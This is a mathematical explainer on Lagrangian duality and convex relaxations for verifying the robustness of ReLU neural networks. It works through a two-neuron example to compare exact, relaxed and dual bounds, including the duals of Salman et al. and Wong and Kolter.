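# Strong duality in neural network robustness verification

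## What does a robustness verifier compute, and what are a primal and a dual problem?

Robustness verification is the task of proving that no small change to an input can alter a neural network's decision. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph as a stop sign, a verifier is a program that tries to prove the label will stay the same when every pixel may brighten or darken by up to one per cent. It treats this as an optimisation problem, the search for the most damaging permitted change, and computes an upper bound on the damage. Either of two problems can give such a bound. The variables of the primal problem are the inputs and neuron values, while those of the dual problem are multipliers that penalise violations of the constraints linking those values. Strong duality means that the two problems have the same optimal value.

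Running a network on many sample inputs does not prove that it is robust. Liu, Strong and colleagues point out in their 2020 survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that the input space is effectively infinite, so nobody can check every input, and that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail under adversarial attack.

### The network, the margin and the exact problem

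A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector $x$, computes $z = Wx + b$ with a weight matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$ (an affine map), and then applies a non-linear activation function to $z$. The commonest activation is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which acts on each entry separately. A ReLU neuron is on when its $z$ is positive, and then passes the value through. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, write the whole chain as

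$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \sigma^{(l)}(z^{(l)}), \qquad l = 0, \dots, L-1,$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the input, $\sigma^{(l)}$ is the activation function and the entries of $z^{(l)}$ are the pre-activations. A last affine map turns $x^{(L)}$ into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every input that the question allows. Usually it is a box around a nominal input, in which each entry may move by at most some $\epsilon$. The margin is the true class's score minus a rival's score. Both scores are affine in $x^{(L)}$, so the margin has the form $c^\top x^{(L)} + c_0$, and the exact problem is

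$$p^*_{\mathcal{O}} = \min \; c^\top x^{(L)} + c_0 \quad \text{subject to } x^{(0)} \in \mathcal{S} \text{ and the network's equations.}$$

There is one such problem for each rival class. If all the minima are positive, the input is robust.

A network small enough to solve by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, and two ReLU neurons:

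$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \text{margin} = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

One can think of a true class with the constant score 2.5 and a rival whose score is the sum of the two neurons. At the nominal input $(0, 0)$ the margin is 2.5. Each pre-activation ranges over $[-2, 2]$, so either neuron may be on or off, and verifiers call such neurons unstable. Once we fix which neurons are on, the margin is an ordinary linear expression, and four cases cover everything:

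| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Margin | Smallest value | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 | $x_1 = 1$ |
| on | off | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 | $(1, 1)$ |
| off | on | $2.5 - x_1 + x_2$ | 0.5 | $(1, -1)$ |
| off | off | 2.5 | 2.5 | everywhere in this case |

The exact minimum is therefore 0.5. It is positive, so the input is robust.

### Why a positive lower bound is a proof and a failed attack is not

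A verifier rarely has to compute the exact minimum margin. Any proven positive lower bound on it, whether 0.01 or 0.5, is enough to show that every allowed input has a positive margin.

An attack bounds the same minimum from above. It searches the perturbation set for an input with a negative margin, often by gradient descent, and the margin at each point it visits is an upper bound on the minimum. If it finds a negative margin, that input is a counterexample and proves that the network is not robust on this set. If it doesn't find one, the network may still have one. Suppose a gradient attack on the running example starts at $(-0.5, 0)$. Both pre-activations equal $-0.5$ there, so both neurons are off and the margin is constant at 2.5 around that point. The gradient is therefore zero and the attack stops, although the true minimum is 0.5. If the constant is 1.5 instead of 2.5, the point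 $(1, 0)$ is a counterexample with margin $-0.5$, but the same attack from the same start still stops at a margin of 1.5.

Liu and colleagues classify verifiers by whether they are sound and whether they are complete. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. All the methods in their survey are sound, but many give up completeness for speed.

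The running example shows how an incomplete verifier can return "unknown" for a robust input. Each pre-activation is at most 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and the margin is at least $2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$. This bound is correct, but because it is negative, it does not prove that the input is robust. The bound is loose because it treats the neurons separately. $z_1 = 2$ requires the input $(1, 1)$ and $z_2 = 2$ requires $(1, -1)$, so no single input achieves both. Much of the work on verification aims to find tighter bounds without too much computation.

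### How hard the exact problem is

We can avoid any loss by solving the exact problem, as we did with the four-case table. But $m$ unstable neurons can have up to $2^m$ on-off patterns, so enumerating them soon becomes infeasible as $m$ grows. The exact problem is also NP-hard, which gives good reason to doubt that any method is fast on all networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP.

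Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a proof that fits on a page. It starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem in NP: given a list of clauses such as "$X_1$ or $X_2$ or $X_3$", can one choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds? Let an input $r_i$ stand for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - r_1 - r_2 - r_3)$$

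is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. (A negated variable enters as $1 - r_i$.) A network that adds up these expressions counts the satisfied clauses, so with $k$ clauses it can output $k$ exactly when the formula has a solution.

Network inputs are real numbers, so they need not correspond to a true-or-false assignment. Setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause expression equal to 1, for any formula. For each input $r$, Bollig's construction therefore adds the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - r) - 0.5$, which is zero only at $r = 0$ and $r = 1$, and the specification requires all these outputs to be zero. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) traced a flaw in earlier published proofs to the same problem, real-valued solutions that matched no true-or-false assignment, though it did not dispute the result those proofs were meant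 to establish.

Restricting the network's shape does not make verification much easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output, the shape of the running example, and for every input set that contains an open region. The class is coNP rather than NP because "the network is robust" is the complement of "a counterexample exists". Narrow networks are no easier if they can be deep. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. They proved the same for the smooth activations tanh, sigmoid and GELU at width six, for a version of the question that allows a small tolerance. Bollig notes that without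 non-linear activations, verification reduces to linear programming, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

NP-hardness alone does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. That conclusion needed an extra assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments. Any lower bound on verification time that rests on the hypothesis is therefore no longer justified.

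The new method does not make verification easy. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Bollig's proof translates formulas into networks, but a faster algorithm for formulas speeds up verification only if someone can translate networks compactly into formulas. No polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of the exact problem unless P equals NP, which remains an open question.

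### Convex problems and their duals

Because the exact problem is hard, most verifiers bound its optimal value using an easier, convex problem. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between any two points on it, and concave if its graph never falls below the chord. A convex problem minimises a convex function over a convex set. Every local minimum of such a problem is a global one, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum. A linear program is a convex problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

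The network's equations make the verification problem nonconvex. For example, the points $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ lie on the graph of the ReLU, but their midpoint $(0, 0.5)$ does not. A convex relaxation replaces the graph with a convex region that contains it.

Duality applies to convex and non-convex problems alike. Take any problem that minimises $f_0(x)$ subject to inequalities $f_i(x) \le 0$ and equations $h_j(x) = 0$. The Lagrangian drops the constraints and charges for violating them instead:

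$$\mathcal{L}(x, \lambda, \nu) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x) + \sum_j \nu_j h_j(x), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ and $\nu_j$ are the multipliers, one per constraint. The dual function $g(\lambda, \nu)$ is the smallest value of the Lagrangian over all $x$ in the problem's domain, whether or not $x$ satisfies the constraints.

The value of $g$ never exceeds the primal minimum. At a point that satisfies the constraints, each equation contributes zero to the Lagrangian and each inequality contributes zero or less, so the Lagrangian is at most $f_0(x)$. Minimising the Lagrangian over a larger set of points, as $g$ does, cannot give a higher value. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that maximise $g$, and by weak duality this maximum, $d^*$, is at most the primal minimum $p^*$. Boyd and Vandenberghe stress in *Convex Optimization* that this holds without convexity,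 and that the dual is a convex optimisation problem even when the primal is not.

A small case shows the mechanism. Minimise $x^2$ subject to $x \ge 1$, where the answer is plainly 1, and write the constraint as $1 - x \le 0$:

- With $\lambda = 1$, the Lagrangian $x^2 + (1 - x)$ has its minimum at $x = 0.5$, and the bound is 0.75.
- With $\lambda = 2$, the Lagrangian $x^2 + 2(1 - x)$ has its minimum at $x = 1$, and the bound is 1.

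The multiplier $\lambda = 1$ was too small, so the minimum fell at a point that violates the constraint. A multiplier that is too large also gives a poor bound (0 at $\lambda = 4$), but the bound is still valid. The best multiplier also measures how much the constraint affects the minimum. Tightening the constraint from $x \ge 1$ to $x \ge 1.01$ raises the minimum by about $2 \times 0.01$.

This makes duals useful for verification. A dual solver can stop at any time, and if $g$ is positive at the current multipliers, those multipliers are a proof of robustness. A primal solver that stops early has only a value above the minimum, which does not prove robustness.

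Strong duality holds when $d^* = p^*$, as it does at $\lambda = 2$ above. It can fail in general but usually holds for convex problems. The standard guarantee is Slater's condition, which requires some point in the interior of the domain to satisfy all the linear constraints and to satisfy every non-linear inequality strictly. As Boyd and Vandenberghe state it, the condition also ensures dual attainment, meaning that some finite multipliers reach $d^*$, as long as the primal minimum is finite. For a linear program, it is enough that some point satisfies the constraints. Slater's condition is not necessary for strong duality, and some relaxed verification problems fail it although their primal and dual values are equal.

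### The duality gap and the relaxation gap

A verifier that solves the dual of a convex relaxation is two steps away from the exact problem, and each step can lose something. Write $p^*_{\mathcal{C}}$ for the minimum of the relaxed problem and $d^*_{\mathcal{C}}$ for the best value of its dual. Then

$$d^*_{\mathcal{C}} \;\le\; p^*_{\mathcal{C}} \;\le\; p^*_{\mathcal{O}}.$$

The difference $p^*_{\mathcal{C}} - d^*_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the duality gap of the relaxed problem. The difference $p^*_{\mathcal{O}} - p^*_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the relaxation gap, which arises because the relaxed problem allows combinations of neuron values that no input produces. Strong duality removes only the duality gap, so it does not by itself make a verifier exact.

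Strong duality can hold for a relaxed problem whose minimum is lower than that of the exact problem. For example, we can minimise $-x$ subject to $x \le 0.5$, where $x$ must be either 0 or 1. Only $x = 0$ is possible, so the exact minimum is 0. If we relax the problem by letting $x$ take any value in $[0, 1]$, the minimum drops to $-0.5$, at $x = 0.5$. With the multiplier $\lambda = 1$ on the constraint $x \le 0.5$, the Lagrangian is $-x + (x - 0.5) = -0.5$ for every $x$, so the dual of the relaxed problem also reaches $-0.5$. The duality gap is zero, so strong duality holds for the relaxed problem, but its minimum is still 0.5 below the exact one.

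Better multipliers can close a duality gap, but no choice of multipliers for a given relaxation can raise the bound above the relaxed minimum $p^*_{\mathcal{C}}$. If the relaxed minimum is negative and the exact minimum is positive, the input is robust, but no dual method for that relaxation can prove it, however long it runs.

A duality gap is defined for a particular problem, and the exact problem has its own dual. In the switch example, one can keep $x$ at 0 or 1 and move only the constraint $x \le 0.5$ into the objective, with multiplier $\lambda$. The dual function is then the smaller of $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2 - 1$. Its maximum is $-0.5$, again at $\lambda = 1$. The exact problem's optimum is 0, so its duality gap is 0.5.

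## How are the relaxed problem and its dual built?

If the perturbation set is convex, as a box is, the only non-convex constraints in the exact problem are the activation equations $x^{(l+1)} = \sigma^{(l)}(z^{(l)})$. A verifier can therefore keep the affine equations and loosen only the activations. For each activation layer it picks a convex function $\underline{\sigma}$ that never rises above $\sigma$ and a concave function $\overline{\sigma}$ that never falls below it, and requires only that the output lie between the two. Salman and colleagues write the resulting relaxed problem as

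$$\min \; c^\top x^{(L)} + c_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}, \quad x^{(l+1)} \ge \underline{\sigma}^{(l)}(z^{(l)}), \quad x^{(l+1)} \le \overline{\sigma}^{(l)}(z^{(l)}),$$

with $x^{(0)} \in \mathcal{S}$ and $\underline{z}^{(l)} \le z^{(l)} \le \overline{z}^{(l)}$ for every layer. The last pair of numbers are the pre-activation bounds, limits on the value entering each neuron that the verifier computes beforehand. The functions $\underline{\sigma}$ and $\overline{\sigma}$ have to bound $\sigma$ only between these limits, so a narrower interval permits a closer fit.

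For any allowed input, the network's true neuron values satisfy all these constraints, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the margin.

### The ReLU triangle

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities:

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le \frac{\overline{z}}{\overline{z} - \underline{z}}\,(z - \underline{z}).$$

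The first two together mean $x \ge \max(0, z)$. The third is the straight line through the two ends of the graph, $(\underline{z}, 0)$ and $(\overline{z}, \overline{z})$. The three lines enclose a triangle whose third corner is the origin. A stable neuron needs no triangle, because the ReLU is either $x = z$ or $x = 0$ on its whole interval.

The triangle is thickest at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to $-\underline{z}\,\overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$. This maximum is 1 with bounds of $-2$ and $2$, but about 0.095 with bounds of $-0.1$ and $2$, so relaxing a nearly stable neuron introduces little error.

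With these inequalities and a box of inputs, the relaxed problem is a linear program. Ehlers used it inside an exact solver to discard many on-off patterns at once, and verifiers still rely on it. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe a close variant that replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, $x \ge \alpha z$. Verifiers solve this variant with either a linear programming solver or a dual method. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) also notes. A single lower line is looser than the pair, since $\max(0, z)$ is the highest of all these lines at each $z$, but one line per side is easier to pass through a network. The slope $\alpha$ appears again below as a dual variable.

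### The optimal layer-wise relaxation

Salman and colleagues define the optimal layer-wise relaxation as the one in which, on the interval, $\underline{\sigma}$ is the greatest convex function below $\sigma$ (its convex envelope) and $\overline{\sigma}$ is the smallest concave function above $\sigma$.

For a single neuron, the region between $\underline{\sigma}$ and $\overline{\sigma}$ is the closed convex hull of the activation's graph, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. This hull is the intersection of all half-planes containing the graph. Each half-plane with a non-vertical edge corresponds to a straight line below or above $\sigma$. The pointwise highest of the lines below is $\underline{\sigma}$, and the pointwise lowest of the lines above is $\overline{\sigma}$. The half-planes with vertical edges only impose the limits $\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}$.

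The ReLU triangle is optimal in this sense. The ReLU is convex, so it is its own convex envelope. Any concave function above it must pass on or above both ends of the graph, and therefore lies on or above the chord between them. The chord also lies above the graph, so it is the smallest such function.

The same construction gives the convex hull of an entire activation layer if the layer is non-interactive, meaning that no two outputs depend on the same input entry. Layers of ReLUs and other entry-wise activations meet this condition, though the other activations have more complicated envelopes than the ReLU's triangle.

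"Optimal" here means optimal for each activation layer separately. Salman and colleagues stress that their relaxation is not the convex hull of the exact problem's whole feasible set. If it were, the relaxation would have no gap, because a linear objective has the same minimum over a compact set as over its convex hull.

The running example shows the difference. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the outputs of its two ReLUs, so that the margin is $2.5 - y_1 - y_2$. Both pre-activations range over $[-2, 2]$, and the upper side of each triangle is $y_i \le (z_i + 2)/2$. Adding the two inequalities gives

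$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; \frac{z_1 + z_2 + 4}{2} \;=\; \frac{2x_1 + 4}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The relaxed margin is therefore at least $-0.5$, and the input $(1, 0)$ attains this bound. Both pre-activations equal 1 there, and the relaxation lets each neuron output 1.5, although a real ReLU would output 1. Because this minimum is negative, the relaxation cannot prove robustness. Its bound is still tighter than the $-1.5$ obtained by treating the neurons separately, because it keeps the constraint $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$.

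### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

In the first layer, the pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so their exact limits over a box are simple to compute. Each weight multiplies the end of its input's range that gives the larger product for the upper limit, or the smaller product for the lower limit. In later layers, the inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons. Interval arithmetic repeats the same calculation with each neuron's range, but it assumes that all the neurons can reach the chosen ends of their ranges at the same time.

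*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) shows how much this assumption can loosen the bounds. Its example is a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, with the input perturbed by up to 0.05. The triangle relaxation followed the true output set closely. The first output stayed between 1.81 and 1.85, but independent ranges for each neuron gave bounds of $-11.68$ and $13.47$.

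The better method is to solve the relaxed problem itself for each earlier neuron. A pre-activation is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, just as the margin is. To bound neuron $j$ of layer $l$, the verifier cuts the network off at that layer and solves

$$\underline{z}^{(l)}_j = \min \; W^{(l)}_{j,:}\, x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}_j$$

subject to the relaxed constraints of layers $0$ to $l-1$. For the upper bound, it minimises the negative of the same expression and flips the sign of the result. Solving for layer $l$ requires triangles only for earlier layers, so the recursion starts at the input and moves forward.

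Suppose we add a second-layer ReLU neuron to the running example, with pre-activation $v = y_1 + y_2 - 2.5$. This is minus the margin, so it is never above $-0.5$, and the neuron's true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives $v \le 2 + 2 - 2.5 = 1.5$, and the relaxed problem, the linear program we have just solved, gives $v \le 0.5$, so both methods class the neuron as unstable. With the limits $[-2.5, 0.5]$, its triangle allows an output of up to 0.5. With the interval limits $[-2.5, 1.5]$, the triangle's upper line is higher, so it allows an output of up to 1.125 even though the first-layer constraints still keep $v$ at or below 0.5. Loose bounds in one layer thus widen the triangles in the next, and the errors can build up with depth.

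This recursion requires a lot of computation. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) counts two linear programs per neuron and describes the method as scaling badly to deep and large networks. Salman and colleagues estimated that testing a network of 10,000 neurons on ten images would require roughly 100,000 linear programs, which would take about eleven days at ten seconds each. Because the programs within a layer are independent, Salman and colleagues ran them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 machines, but the layers still had to be processed in order.

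Other methods get valid but looser bounds with less computation. *BaB-prob* (2025) lists interval arithmetic and linear bound propagation, which it also uses for the network's output. Wong and Kolter bound each layer with a quick dual solution instead of a linear programming solver. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) also uses a dual for these bounds, and it can be stopped early, which helps when there are thousands of neurons to bound.

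Ehlers adds a step that tightens the bounds on each neuron. He computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic and builds a linear program from the whole network and the specification, which in his formulation describes the counterexample the solver searches for. He then minimises and maximises each neuron's value over this program. The new bounds give tighter triangles, and the process can repeat.

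This extra constraint is enough to prove that the input in the running example is robust. A counterexample must have a margin of zero or less, so $y_1 + y_2 \ge 2.5$. The triangles give $y_1 + y_2 \le x_1 + 2$, so $x_1 \ge 0.5$. Since $x_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, both pre-activations are at least $-0.5$. The triangles for the interval $[-0.5, 2]$ have the upper side $y_i \le 0.8(z_i + 0.5)$. Adding the two bounds gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 0.8(2x_1 + 1) \le 2.4$, which contradicts $y_1 + y_2 \ge 2.5$, so no counterexample exists.

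The limit of $-0.5$ holds for every counterexample, which is all the argument needs, though some other allowed inputs violate it (at $(-1, -1)$ the first pre-activation is $-2$). The relaxed minimum of $-0.5$ therefore depends on using triangles on $[-2, 2]$, and a verifier with tighter intervals can improve on it. The rest of this section keeps the bounds at $[-2, 2]$, which are the bounds the layer-by-layer recursion gives without the specification.

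### The Lagrangian separates by layer

To form the dual, we put a multiplier on each constraint that connects one variable to another. Let $\mu^{(l)}$ be the multipliers on the affine equations. They can have either sign. Let $\underline{\lambda}^{(l)} \ge 0$ and $\overline{\lambda}^{(l)} \ge 0$ be the multipliers on the lower and upper activation bounds. The Lagrangian of Salman and colleagues is then

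$$\begin{aligned} \mathcal{L} = \; & c^\top x^{(L)} + c_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \mu^{(l)\top}\big(z^{(l)} - W^{(l)}x^{(l)} - b^{(l)}\big) \\ & + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \underline{\lambda}^{(l)\top}\big(\underline{\sigma}^{(l)}(z^{(l)}) - x^{(l+1)}\big) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \overline{\lambda}^{(l)\top}\big(x^{(l+1)} - \overline{\sigma}^{(l)}(z^{(l)})\big). \end{aligned}$$

The bracket after each inequality multiplier is positive exactly when its constraint fails, so a violation raises the Lagrangian. The limits on the input and pre-activations have no multipliers. They stay in the problem's domain because minimising over a box is easy.

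Once the constraints have moved into the objective, no term contains two different variables. We can collect the terms for each variable and minimise them separately. With the shorthand $\lambda^{(l)} = \overline{\lambda}^{(l)} - \underline{\lambda}^{(l)}$, the terms are:

- for the last activations, $\big(c + \lambda^{(L-1)}\big)^\top x^{(L)}$
- for the activations of each earlier hidden layer, $\big(\lambda^{(l-1)} - W^{(l)\top}\mu^{(l)}\big)^\top x^{(l)}$
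- for the input, $-\big(W^{(0)\top}\mu^{(0)}\big)^\top x^{(0)}$
- for the pre-activations, $\underline{\lambda}^{(l)\top}\underline{\sigma}^{(l)}(z^{(l)}) + \mu^{(l)\top}z^{(l)} - \overline{\lambda}^{(l)\top}\overline{\sigma}^{(l)}(z^{(l)})$

and a constant, $c_0 - \sum_l b^{(l)\top}\mu^{(l)}$, is left over.

The domain contains no limits on the hidden activations $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(L)}$. In the primal, the activation constraints kept them in range, but those constraints are now only penalties. If the coefficient of one such activation is positive, the minimisation can send that activation to $-\infty$, and if the coefficient is negative, to $+\infty$. In both cases the dual function is $-\infty$, which is a valid bound but a useless one. A finite bound therefore requires all these coefficients to be zero:

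$$\lambda^{(L-1)} = -c, \qquad \lambda^{(l-1)} = W^{(l)\top}\mu^{(l)} \quad \text{for } l = L-1, \dots, 1.$$

The first equation fixes $\lambda$ at the last layer, and the second propagates it backward through the transposed weight matrices. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, also moves backward through these matrices.

### One signed multiplier in place of two

These equations fix the difference $\overline{\lambda} - \underline{\lambda}$ for each neuron but not the two multipliers themselves. Many pairs have the same difference, for example $(1, 0)$, $(3, 2)$ and $(11, 10)$. The best pair is always the one in which at least one multiplier is zero. Suppose both are positive, and let $t$ be the smaller of them. Subtracting $t$ from both leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. It changes the pre-activation term by

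$$t\,\big(\overline{\sigma}(z) - \underline{\sigma}(z)\big) \ge 0$$

at every $z$, so the minimum over $z$ cannot fall.

A single signed number $\lambda$ can therefore replace the pair of multipliers. A positive $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the upper bound, and the absolute value of a negative $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the lower bound. The sign matches how each neuron affects the margin. At the top layer, for example, a positive $\lambda$ means a negative entry in $c$, so a larger output lowers the margin and the upper bound is the one that matters.

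Writing $\lambda^+ = \max(\lambda, 0)$ and $\lambda^- = \max(-\lambda, 0)$, each neuron contributes

$$h(\mu, \lambda) = \min_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \Big\{ \mu z - \lambda^+\,\overline{\sigma}(z) + \lambda^-\,\underline{\sigma}(z) \Big\},$$

and the dual problem is

$$d^*_{\mathcal{C}} = \max_{\mu^{(0)}, \dots, \mu^{(L-1)}} \; c_0 - \sum_{l} b^{(l)\top}\mu^{(l)} + \min_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \Big\{-\big(W^{(0)\top}\mu^{(0)}\big)^\top x\Big\} + \sum_{l,\,j} h\big(\mu^{(l)}_j, \lambda^{(l)}_j\big),$$

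where the two equations above determine every $\lambda$ from the $\mu$ of the layer above it. One free number per neuron remains, and it may take any real value.

The dual is an unconstrained maximisation of a concave function. At a fixed $z$, the expression in braces is linear in $\mu$. As a function of $\lambda$, it has slope $-\underline{\sigma}(z)$ below zero and $-\overline{\sigma}(z)$ above zero. The slope cannot increase as $\lambda$ passes zero, so the expression is concave. A minimum of concave functions is also concave.

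Evaluating it is cheap. If each entry of the input may move by $\epsilon$ around a nominal input $\hat{x}$, the input term is $-v^\top \hat{x} - \epsilon\|v\|_1$ with $v = W^{(0)\top}\mu^{(0)}$, where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For an unstable ReLU with the triangle relaxation, the expression in braces is linear or has a single kink at zero, so we only have to compare its values at three points:

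$$h(\mu, \lambda) = \min\big\{\, \mu\,\underline{z}, \;\; 0, \;\; (\mu - \lambda)\,\overline{z} \,\big\}.$$

One evaluation of the dual function therefore takes about as much work as one backward pass through the network.

### The dual of the running example

In the example $c = (-1, -1)$ and $c_0 = 2.5$, so $\lambda = 1$ for both neurons and only the upper sides of the triangles matter. The biases are zero. Give both affine equations the same multiplier $m$, between 0 and 1. (The two neurons play symmetric roles, so there is nothing to gain from different values.) The input term is the minimum of $-2m\,x_1$ over $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$, which is $-2m$. Each neuron contributes $\min\{-2m, 0, 2m - 2\}$, or equivalently $-\max(2m, 2 - 2m)$. The dual function is

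$$g(m) = 2.5 - 2m - 2\max(2m,\, 2 - 2m).$$

| $m$ | Minimising value of each $z_i$ | Lower bound $g(m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $-1.5$ |
| 0.25 | 2 | $-1$ |
| 0.5 | anything in $[-2, 2]$ | $-0.5$ |
| 0.75 | $-2$ | $-2$ |
| 1 | $-2$ | $-3.5$ |

All five values are valid lower bounds on the margin. The largest, $-0.5$, equals the minimum we found for the relaxed primal problem. Weak duality implies that no other multipliers can give a larger bound, so both problems are solved and the duality gap is zero.

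The table also shows the effect of the multiplier. At $m = 0$ there is no penalty for breaking the link between the input and the pre-activations, so both pre-activations go to 2 and the bound is $-1.5$, as in the neuron-by-neuron argument. At $m = 0.25$, raising $z_i$ by one unit adds 0.25 to the penalty term but lowers the margin by 0.5 through the upper line, so both pre-activations still go to 2. At $m = 0.75$ the added penalty is larger than the reduction in the margin, and they fall to $-2$. At $m = 0.5$, the slope of the upper line, the two effects cancel. All pre-activations then give the same minimum value, so the ones that the input $(1, 0)$ produces are among the minimisers.

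The upper line is $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$, and its constant 1 enters the Lagrangian as $-\overline{\lambda} \cdot 1$. At $m = 0.5$ the two constants subtract 2 in total, so the bound is $2.5 - 1 - 2 = -0.5$. Salman and colleagues print the constant term with a plus sign in their formula for relaxations with one straight line on each side. That would give $2.5 - 1 + 2 = 3.5$, which cannot be a lower bound because the exact minimum is 0.5. The error is only in the printed formula. Their Lagrangian has the right sign, so it is the better starting point for an implementation.

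### Wong and Kolter's dual

Wong and Kolter had already derived a dual of the triangle relaxation, and it looks different. They wanted to train networks to be provably robust, which meant bounding the margin for every training example and every rival class, far too often for a linear programming solver. Their dual has the form of a backward network. In the notation used here, it starts from $\lambda^{(L-1)} = -c$, passes down through $\lambda^{(l-1)} = W^{(l)\top}\mu^{(l)}$, and computes each $\mu$ from the $\lambda$ of the same neuron:

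$$\mu = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the neuron is always off,} \\ \lambda & \text{if it is always on,} \\ \dfrac{\overline{z}}{\overline{z} - \underline{z}}\,\lambda^+ - \alpha\,\lambda^- & \text{if it is unstable.} \end{cases}$$

The only free variables are the numbers $\alpha \in [0, 1]$, one per unstable neuron.

The two duals differ because of how they treat the limits on the pre-activations. Salman and colleagues keep $\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}$ in the domain when they minimise the Lagrangian. Wong and Kolter's linear program has no separate limits on $z$, so $z$ is free, and again the minimum is finite only if the multipliers satisfy a relation. When $\lambda > 0$, the unstable neuron's term is linear in $z$ with slope $\mu - \lambda\,\overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$, which must be zero. When $\lambda < 0$, the term is $\mu z + \lambda^-\max(0, z)$, which is bounded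 below exactly when $\mu$ lies between $-\lambda^-$ and 0, that is, when $\mu = -\alpha\lambda^-$ for some $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$. The same reasoning applies to stable neurons.

Wong and Kolter's dual is therefore the unconstrained dual restricted to certain values of $\mu$. The restriction usually does not weaken the bound. For an unstable neuron, the triangle's corners already keep $z$ within its limits, and for a stable one, the limits usually follow from the constraints of earlier layers. The linear programs with and without these limits then have the same minimum, and their duals have the same optimal value. A case split is an exception. If a verifier assumes that an unstable neuron is on, the equation $x = z$ does not exclude negative $z$, so the program also needs the constraint $z \ge 0$.

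In the running example both values of $\lambda$ are positive, so Wong and Kolter's dual has nothing left to choose. It sets $\mu = 0.5$ for both neurons and reaches $-0.5$ at once. To see $\alpha$ at work, change the margin to $2.5 - y_1 + y_2$. Now $\lambda_2 = -1$, and the second neuron's multiplier is $\mu_2 = -\alpha$. The bound is

$$2.5 - |0.5 - \alpha| - |0.5 + \alpha| - 1.$$

The slope of the line below the second ReLU is $\alpha$. The bound equals 0.5, the exact minimum of this new margin, for every $\alpha$ up to 0.5, then falls to $-0.5$ at $\alpha = 1$. If the slope is too steep, the bound is negative and no longer proves robustness. In practice, Wong and Kolter set $\alpha$ to $\overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$ instead of optimising it. This gives 0.5 here, and a single backward pass then computes the bound.

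The paper justifies merging the upper and lower multipliers by saying that the upper and lower sides of the triangle cannot both hold with equality. This argument has a small gap, because both do hold with equality at the two outer corners. The conclusion still holds because the inequality with $t$ above also covers those corners.

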